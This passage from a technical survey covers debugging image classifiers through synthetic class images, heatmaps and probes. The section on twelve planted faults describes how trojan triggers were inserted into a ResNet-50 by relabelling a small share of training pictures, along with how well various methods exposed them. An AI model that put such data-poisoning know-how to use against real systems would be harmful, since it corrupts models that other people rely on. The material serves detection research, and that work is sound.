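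*Probing the Probes*, a 2025 study, offers some evidence in the other direction. A probe is a small linear classifier that detects a concept, such as "car", from a network's activations. The study trained several kinds of probe on a ResNet-50 with fixed weights, then used gradient ascent to find images whose activations pointed in the direction each probe had learned. The table compares three kinds. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

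| Probe | What it learns from | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Pictures with and without the concept | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Pattern | The difference between the average activations for the two groups | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Segmentation | The outline of the object in each picture | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The images for classifier and pattern probes were typically indistinguishable. Segmentation probes were about 20 percentage points less accurate than classifier probes, but their images had many of the same features, so a large difference in accuracy need not produce an obvious difference between images.

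One difference that did appear between the images correctly indicated which probes relied on the background. The images for segmentation probes had less water around boats and less road around cars than those for classifier probes. Replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs lowered the segmentation probes' accuracy by about 4 percentage points and the classifier probes' by about 28.

The amount of training data had a similar effect. With more pictures, classifier probes became more accurate and their images for "dog" began to show eyes and snouts, while pattern probes hardly improved and their images hardly changed.

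The study also deliberately trained probes on the wrong pictures. For each concept, it collected pictures that lacked the concept but that the ordinary probe had misclassified as containing it, and trained a new probe to detect those. For "car", these were largely pictures of roads and buildings. The new probes were never given an example of their concept, yet they averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes in that experiment. The images for both "car" probes contained vegetation and stretches of road. Subtracting the direction that the two probes shared made these features much fainter.

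Comparing images can miss a fault that the models share. The images for the ordinary probe and the badly trained one looked similar because both probes relied on the same spurious cue. Likewise, if every dumbbell photograph in a dataset includes an arm, retraining with five new seeds will probably give five more networks whose class images contain arms. Comparing those images can reveal a fault in one training run, but to find a fault in the shared data, the developer needs a network trained on different photographs.

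These results apply only indirectly to whole networks. All the probes used the same ResNet-50, so every search ran through the same layers, which may be why the images were so similar. Networks trained separately could differ more, even if none of them had a fault.

### One image that divides two networks

Instead of making one image for each network and comparing them by eye, a developer can search for a single image on which the networks disagree. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, do this with a diffusion model. If $f$ and $g$ are the two classifiers and $y$ is a class, they look for

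$$\max_z\; \left[\,p_f(y \mid G(z)) - p_g(y \mid G(z))\,\right]$$

Here $G$ is the diffusion model, and $z$ contains its inputs, the starting noise and the numerical codes for the prompt. The search starts from a prompt asking for a photograph of the class and takes 15 steps. Each step changes $z$ to make the first classifier more confident and the second less so. Features that both classifiers rely on equally cancel out.

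Both networks score the same picture, so even if the prior produces poor images of some classes, the comparison no longer involves two images of unequal quality. The prior also keeps the search away from many irrelevant differences. Without a prior, a search on the linear classifiers with weights (11, −9) and (1, 1) would follow the difference between their weights, (10, −10), and make one pixel bright and the other dark. With a prior that allows only realistic pictures, which here have two equal pixels, the search correctly finds no disagreement, because the classifiers give every such picture the same score.

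Augustin and colleagues compared an adversarially trained (robust) vision transformer with a standard one. The pictures that only the robust network recognised kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. Those that only the standard network recognised had richer textures and altered shapes. This agrees with earlier evidence that robust networks rely more on shape.

They then compared CLIP, which classifies a picture by how well it matches the name of each class, with a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The search found several kinds of picture that CLIP misclassified:

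| Class that CLIP chose | What the picture showed |
|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles |
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space |

CLIP seems to have responded to parts of the class names. Replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer made little difference, which suggests that the errors came from CLIP and not from the comparison network.

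Augustin and colleagues also looked for real photographs of the same kinds. They found many that confirmed the errors with bridges and spoons, but only a few for the space bar. The ConvNeXt also classified some real waffles as waffle irons with high confidence, so both networks made that mistake. In ImageNet's validation set, CLIP labelled seven of the 50 viaducts (14%) as steel arch bridges.

The method does not show which network is at fault. When Augustin and colleagues compared a vision transformer with a ConvNeXt, one picture showed empty wine glasses, which the ConvNeXt classified as "goblet" and the transformer as "red wine". They considered both wrong. They also compared working models of different types rather than a faulty network with a sound one. Any two non-identical networks will disagree about some picture, even if they differ only in their random seeds. A disagreement points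 to a fault only if it is larger than the disagreements between sound networks, or different in kind.

### A fair comparison

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who suspects that one network was badly trained:

1. Train five more networks with the same architecture, without the suspected fault and with different seeds. Check that their validation accuracy is normal.
2. Choose the prior and settings on some other network, then use them unchanged for all six. Rescale the gradients so that larger scores do not affect the result.
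3. Run the search ten times for each class and network, and keep every image.
4. Show the six sets of images in random order to someone who doesn't know which is which, and ask them to pick the worst.
5. Repeat with a second prior, such as total variation instead of a generator.
6. Test whatever difference the rater describes on real photographs.

The five extra training runs take a lot of compute, so checks that need less should come first, such as measuring validation accuracy and looking at the preprocessed training photographs.

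If the suspect is no different from the others, a rater has a 1 in 6 chance of picking it for any one class. If the picks are independent, the probability of picking it for three classes in a row is $(1/6)^3 = 1/216$, or about 0.5%. The probability of picking it for at least two of the three is 16/216, or 7.4%, so that result is much weaker evidence of a difference.

The picks may well not be independent. Suppose the seed of one of the six sound networks makes its images slightly noisier for every class. The rater will then pick that network all three times, and the chance that it is the suspect is 1 in 6, not 1 in 216. Using a different rater for each class doesn't help, because the noise comes from the network.

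Training more than one network with the suspected fault solves this problem. The developer could train three networks with the fault and nine without it, all with different seeds, and ask the rater to find the three faulty ones. There are 220 ways to choose three networks out of twelve. If the fault has no effect on the images, each choice is equally likely to be right, so the rater's chance of success is 1/220, even if some seeds give noisier images than others. This only works for a fault the developer can reproduce, such as a wrong setting.

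A small probability is also weaker evidence of a fault if the developer tests many networks. Among 216 sound networks, each with its own controls, an average of one would fail the three-class test by chance.

The test on photographs matters most, because class images may raise the score in ways that photographs never do. If the rater says the suspect's dumbbells have more arms attached, the developer could remove the arms from 100 photographs of dumbbells and count how many each network then misclassifies. If the suspect makes about as many mistakes as the five controls, it doesn't depend on arms any more than they do, even if the rater picked it out every time.

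## Tests of whether people find faults with these images

The comparison just described relies on a person being able to tell from synthetic images what is wrong with a network. Researchers have tested this ability in two ways. Some asked people to use synthetic images to predict how a unit would respond to photographs. Others planted known faults in a network and asked people to identify them.

### Synthetic images against real photographs

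In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested units inside Inception-V1. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the one with the strong activation. To guide the choice, the participant also saw nine images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were either synthetic images made by activation maximisation or real photographs.

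Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with real photographs. With photographs they were also more confident and, when right, 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without a guide, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 72% of the time when guided by synthetic images and 91% when guided by photographs. With only a single high-activation image as a guide, their accuracy fell to 64% and 73%. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Units that the researchers had picked for their clear images weren't significantly easier than random ones, so hand-picked examples in publications may be less misleading than critics feared.

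Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as a guide because the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to account for how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer for most faults a developer cares about, but not for a fault whose trigger appears in none of the available photographs.

### Predicting what happens when part of a picture is covered

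If synthetic images separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, they should help people predict how changing a picture will affect that activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers themselves.

Researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Fifty crowd workers did the task with each type of guide.

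| Guide or strategy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No guide | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Real photographs, alone, blurred or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| No guide, always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |

Synthetic images helped people make about seven more correct decisions in every hundred, and photographs helped just as much. The two researchers who had designed the task beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. However, the covered square had a fixed size and shape, so it often couldn't hide exactly the part that mattered.

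Later synthesis methods may do better. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* used nearly the same task to evaluate MACO, with 174 participants and three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). Both the type of image and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly, so a result for one method on one network may not hold for other methods or networks.

### Newer networks are no easier to read

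Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of picking the strongly activating photograph with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 crowd workers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million pictures instead of ImageNet's 1 million.

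Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. With photographs as a guide, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did worse with synthetic images for every network where these were tested. The study used no synthetic images for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them.

For debugging, the relation between people's scores and network accuracy matters more. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, and people tended to score lower with synthetic images from the more accurate networks. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary one, in line with the earlier results on robust networks.

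The settings may explain part of the fall in scores, because researchers had developed most of the synthesis method on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the reward for variety for each unit, but they could not revisit every other choice.

They also ran a slightly harder version of the task on two ResNet-50 networks, using photographs from about the top and bottom 1% of activations instead of those with the very highest and lowest. People guided by synthetic images then did little better than chance. This fits the theorem from the previous section, since knowing what produces extreme activations need not help with those in between.

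### How far this carries over to class images

All these studies tested hidden units, which, unlike classes, have no names. Someone who must choose which of two photographs gets the higher "banana" score can pick the one with a banana in it without seeing a class image, so high accuracy on such a test would be little evidence that class images help. A useful test would need photographs that people can't choose between from the name alone, such as a bare dumbbell and an arm without a dumbbell.

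Testing units at a different depth would probably not change the results. In most of the nine networks, how well people understood a unit had little to do with how early or late its layer was, at least when they had photographs as a guide. But Borowski and colleagues caution that their task cannot show whether synthetic images help people compare different networks, which a developer looking for a badly trained one has to do.

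### Twelve planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested class images directly. They planted 12 faults, which they call trojans, in an ImageNet ResNet-50. Each fault makes the network choose a particular wrong class when a picture contains a particular trigger:

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
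|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji makes anything a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | An elephant-skin texture makes anything "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that is naturally in the picture | A fork makes anything a "cicada" | 31–43% |

To plant a patch or style fault, the researchers altered and relabelled 1 in 3,000 training pictures, then trained the network for two more passes through the data. To plant an object fault, they changed only the labels, on about 1 picture in 1,500. Some faults worked only on one kind of picture. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an "orangutan". Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

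They then used nine synthesis methods to make images for each fault, and kept the ten of every hundred that best met the search's objective. A thousand people took part, a hundred for each method and another hundred who saw the images from all nine. For each fault, a participant saw the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time on average. If everyone who couldn't tell guessed at random, with a 12.5% chance of being right, then people recognised the trigger only about 42% of the time, since 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.125 is roughly 0.49. No method reliably revealed the style faults.

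How well class activation maximisation worked depended on the image prior. The version that builds the image from waves was among the worst methods, with no convincing evidence of success. The version that uses a small second network (a CPPN) to calculate each pixel's colour from its position was one of the four best. Both versions maximised the same class scores in the same faulty network, so a developer who tried only the first might have concluded that the network had no faults.

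Images of hidden units were less useful than images of the class itself. For each fault, Casper and colleagues made images of ten units in the layer before the class scores, choosing those that raised the target class's score most. They suggest that the trigger activates a combination of units, and that drawing units one by one adds distracting features. A suspicious class image may therefore be hard to trace to a single unit.

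The other three leading methods look for something that changes the network's decision when added to another picture. Two use an image generator to draw a patch that makes the network assign many pictures to the target class. The third, SNAFUE, looks for pieces of real photographs that activate the network much as such patches do. All three methods suit this benchmark well because a trigger also works by being added to other pictures.

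People did best when shown the images from all nine methods, though not by a statistically significant margin. Different methods succeeded on different faults, and it was hard to predict which would work on which. This supports the earlier advice to repeat a search with a second prior.

The benchmark is easier than real debugging in several ways. The methods were given the affected class, whereas a developer might have to check all 1,000. Participants knew the answer was one of eight options. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to create unusually strong associations. But many real faults appear in far more than 1 in 3,000 training pictures, as the dumbbell arms probably did.

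### Why a class's normal features hide a fault

A 2024 competition invited new methods for the same network. Its organisers and entrants describe the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). One entry, Prototype Generation, was close to ordinary class activation maximisation. It optimised pixels directly, with weak priors and a reward for variety. Its creators, Tagade and Rumbelow, found that maximising the class score tended to hide the faults behind the class's stronger, normal features. They replaced the score with an objective based on the similarity of activations, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

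A simple example shows why it happens. Suppose a picture contains an amount $a$ of cicada features and an amount $b$ of fork features, and the search may choose any amounts with $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$. If the faulty network's score for "cicada" is

$$S = 10a + 3b$$

then the best picture has $a = 0.96$ and $b = 0.29$. The fork makes up only 8% of the squared total, and a person would see a cicada with perhaps a hint of metal. Now suppose a sound network scores the same picture $10a$. The difference between the two scores is $3b$, so a search that maximises the difference produces nothing but fork.

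Another entry, FEUD, penalised resemblance to the target class, then used a diffusion model to make the result more realistic. RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of one of the earlier patch generators, also kept its patches from resembling the target class, and compared the faulty network's mistakes with a sound network's. It set a record on the 12 known faults.

*TextCAVs* (2024), which came third in the competition, produces words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP to turn the name of a concept, such as "fork", into a direction in the classifier's activations, then measures how much a small step in that direction raises the class score. It ranks concepts by how much more they affect the faulty network than a sound one, which removes concepts that belong to the class anyway.

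The organisers also planted four secret faults triggered by natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The entrants had to name these triggers themselves. TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 identified all four. FEUD and Prototype Generation each found three, and Prototype Generation's fourth guess, a Christmas tree, was close to a potted plant. SNAFUE found only the spoon.

Experts can find some hidden faults from synthetic images without a list of options. But both methods with a perfect result involve comparing the network with a sound one, which a developer may not have if they suspect all their networks of the same fault. The style faults were hard to find in the competition too.

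### Faulty networks that a program tried to pick out

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether images from a faulty network differ from those of normal networks more than normal networks' images differ from one another. This question is closer to the one in the previous section. They used 12 normal ResNet-50 networks with different seeds and 24 networks trained in unusual ways. A program compared the images, with no human participants.

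Their synthetic images were caricatures, which are relatives of class images. A caricature starts with a photograph, and gradient ascent looks for a picture that strongly repeats the activations the photograph produced in one layer. If $z$ is the suspect network's picture, $z_1$ to $z_{12}$ are those of the normal networks, and $d$ is a measure of visual difference, the anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\text{average of } d(z, z_i)}{\text{average of } d(z_i, z_j)}$$

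The program flagged a network if its average score over 50 photographs was higher than every normal network's. The table compares caricatures with integrated gradients, a heatmap method that averages gradients along a path from a blank picture to the photograph.

| Unusual training | Networks | Flagged by caricatures | Flagged by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
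| Adversarial training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Photographs in altered styles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planted trigger | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Class number printed in the corner of some photographs | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All photographs of one class removed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the networks in the first three rows were noticeably less accurate, so a developer would already have known about them. Most networks in the other rows had near-normal accuracy, and in those rows the methods disagreed or failed. The caricatures revealed all six planted triggers but only one of the four networks that had learned to read the printed number.

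The test on missing classes seems unfair, because 50 random photographs have only about a 5% chance of including any particular class. Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the anomaly scores were higher for photographs of the missing class. Caricatures scored between 32% and 67%, depending on the class and layer, where 50% is chance. A class image might do better, since it starts from the class itself and a network trained without backpacks has not learned what they look like. But any table of accuracy by class would also reveal this fault, because the network's accuracy on backpacks would be zero.

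### Which faults heatmaps reveal

Heatmaps are the most common alternative to class images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested heatmaps on four kinds of fault. For the first, they trained a small network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network distinguished sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds, and the heatmaps correctly highlighted them.

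Wrong labels were harder to find. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a network trained with the correct label, because the animal is in the same place whatever its label. Heatmaps could also look similar when a network received a completely different kind of picture from those it had learned to classify.

For the last fault, the researchers replaced VGG16's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same maps even when the upper layers were random. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient back to the pixels but discards negative values at each ReLU. It can show crisp outlines of an object without showing how the upper layers use them.

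In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers deciding whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. They saw photographs, the network's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, and answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With two kinds of heatmap, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for the network that relied on backgrounds. With the third kind, it was 3 for both. Some people still recommended the network that relied on backgrounds. Participants firmly rejected the network with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

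This result may depend on the task, because many people can recognise dog breeds but might rely more on the heatmaps with chest X-rays. The result still shows how a study can overrate an explanation. If people see predictions and images together, they may find faults from the predictions alone, so a test of class images should include a group that sees only the predictions.

A follow-up paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), found that three types of explanation failed when the user did not know which spurious cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested a spurious cue that the network didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favourable assessment of some methods and proposes a common measure for comparing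 them in this situation. Neither result is about class images, but people looking at those images face the same difficulty with an unexpected cue.

### Choosing a plant classifier from its heatmaps

Mostafa, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Guided Backpropagation to Select Convolutional Neural Networks for Plant Classification*, used guided backpropagation to choose how many layers a network should have. They made a map for every layer and measured how similar each pair of maps was, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network with $n$ layers, they then split the layers after layer $k$ and averaged the similarity across the split:

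$$C_k = \frac{1}{k(n-k)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} s_{i,j}$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity of the maps for layers $i$ and $j$. As $k$ increases, $C_k$ rises steeply and then levels off. They take the levelling as a sign that later layers add little, and recommend a network about as deep as the point where the curve levels off. The curve had almost the same shape after one pass through the training data as at the end, so a developer would not have to train every candidate fully. Training the full ResNet-50 took 73 hours on one dataset.

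The method recommended a shortened ResNet-50, with three of its five blocks, for two collections of plant pictures:

| Network | Test accuracy, weed seedlings | Test accuracy, crop leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 95.53% | 99.17% |
| Three blocks (recommended) | 95.14% | 99.29% |
| Four blocks | 94.21% | 96.91% |
| Full ResNet-50 | 96.70% | 98.04% |

The recommended network was the most accurate of the four on crop leaves but only third on weed seedlings. Also, guided backpropagation barely depends on the weights in upper layers, so the curve might be stable because it mostly reflects the network's architecture, which training doesn't change. Running the method on an untrained network would test this.

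*Visualizing Feature Maps for Model Selection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from the same group (Mostafa, Mondal and colleagues), suggests that overfitted networks rely more on the background. It counts a network as overfitted if training accuracy exceeds test accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. By this definition, a developer can find an overfitted network from those two accuracies alone, and the maps can at most help to explain the overfitting.

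The 2022 paper tests the background's influence more directly by blacking out everything except the green parts of each picture. On crop leaves, the full ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98% to 24%, and the recommended network's fell from 99% to 63%. This is strong evidence of a difference between the networks that ordinary test accuracy didn't show, and it came from changing the photographs. Mostafa and colleagues propose, but did not run, a study of whether experts can recognise an overfitted network from unlabelled maps.

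If experts mark the relevant parts of each input, a program can score a heatmap by how much of it falls inside those parts. Zhang and colleagues did this for two networks that detect corrupted stretches in recordings from a light-based pulse sensor. On average, 50.78% of one network's heatmap fell inside the stretches the experts had marked, compared with 36.03% for the other. Across their experiments, such scores correlated only weakly to moderately with accuracy, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

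### What each tool costs and can reach

Loss and accuracy curves take almost no extra work, because training produces them anyway. Accuracy by subgroup takes more, since someone has to label the groups, but it can reveal faults that don't show in the average. Suppose 5% of dumbbell photographs have no arm in them, and a network classifies only 30% of these correctly but 98% of the rest. Its overall accuracy on dumbbells is still 94.6%.

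Finding the real photographs that score highest for each class also takes little compute. One forward pass for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs gives the scores for all 1,000 classes, and a developer who has measured validation accuracy has already run these passes. Generating ten class images for every class, at 500 steps each, takes 5 million forward and 5 million backward passes. Generating ten for a single suspicious class takes 5,000 of each.

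| Tool | Extra cost | Faults it can reach | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and accuracy curves | Almost none | Too little training, overfitting | Anything that affects training and validation data alike, such as the colour-channel bug |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Labels for each group | Spurious cues that someone suspects | Cues that nobody thought to label |
| Highest-scoring photographs | Little or none | Cues visible in the collection | Triggers absent from the collection |
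| Heatmaps | At least one backward pass per photograph | Reliance on a background or patch | Wrong labels, colours and blur |
| Class images | Hundreds of passes per image | Wrong colours, and cues absent from the available photographs | Styles, and weak cues hidden by normal features |

The main evidence for class images is in the last row. Before testing the synthesis methods, Casper and colleagues gave 16 heatmap methods photographs that already contained the trigger patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. The synthesis methods needed no such photographs. If photographs that trigger the fault are available, though, checking how the network classifies them may be simpler than using either kind of method.

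Paying people can cost more than computing. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on crowd workers would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, 30 answers for each of 1,000 classes would cost about $3,750 per network.

### Language models as readers

This cost is one reason to use a model instead of people to interpret the images. In the 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues also gave CLIP the multiple-choice questions, and people did better and more consistently than it did. But CLIP dates from 2021, and current models that process images and text are far more capable, so the result is a poor guide to what they could do.

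Recent work mostly uses models to interpret real photographs. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people named what each of two features in a vision model responded to, after looking at five photographs that strongly activated it. One responded to bare branches and the other to water. The study's automated pipeline performs the same task. Even with only two features, the experiment took participants 25 minutes on average, which shows why researchers want to automate it.

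*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) uses a large vision-language model to compare explanations of individual predictions with a person's description of what the class should depend on. To save effort, it checks only the training images that the classifier labels with the highest confidence. The reasoning is that spurious cues are easier to learn than real features, so a network that relies on them tends to be unusually confident.

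*SPELUNKA* (October 2026) looks for unexpected associations in models that match pictures with text. One model writes a caption for every photograph in a dataset, and another extracts a list of objects, descriptions and settings from the captions. The method then tests which of these the examined model wrongly associates with a given query. Nobody has to guess the cue in advance, but it has to appear in both the photographs and their captions, so the method would miss a colour shift that the captions don't mention.

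*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches for spurious cues without needing a person to interpret images. It measures how strongly a vision transformer relies on each internal feature to recognise a class, and how often that feature appears with the class in a varied set of photographs. A feature that the network relies on heavily but that rarely appears with the class is probably a spurious cue. For example, arms would stand out if the network relied on them to recognise dumbbells but most dumbbells in the varied set lay on the floor.

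DEXTER, which uses a model to write bias reports, comes closer to automated reading of class images. The 12 planted faults would be a demanding test for such a model because the right answers are known. Even an excellent model would need the search to produce images with recognisable objects, and people could recognise almost nothing in the images built from waves.
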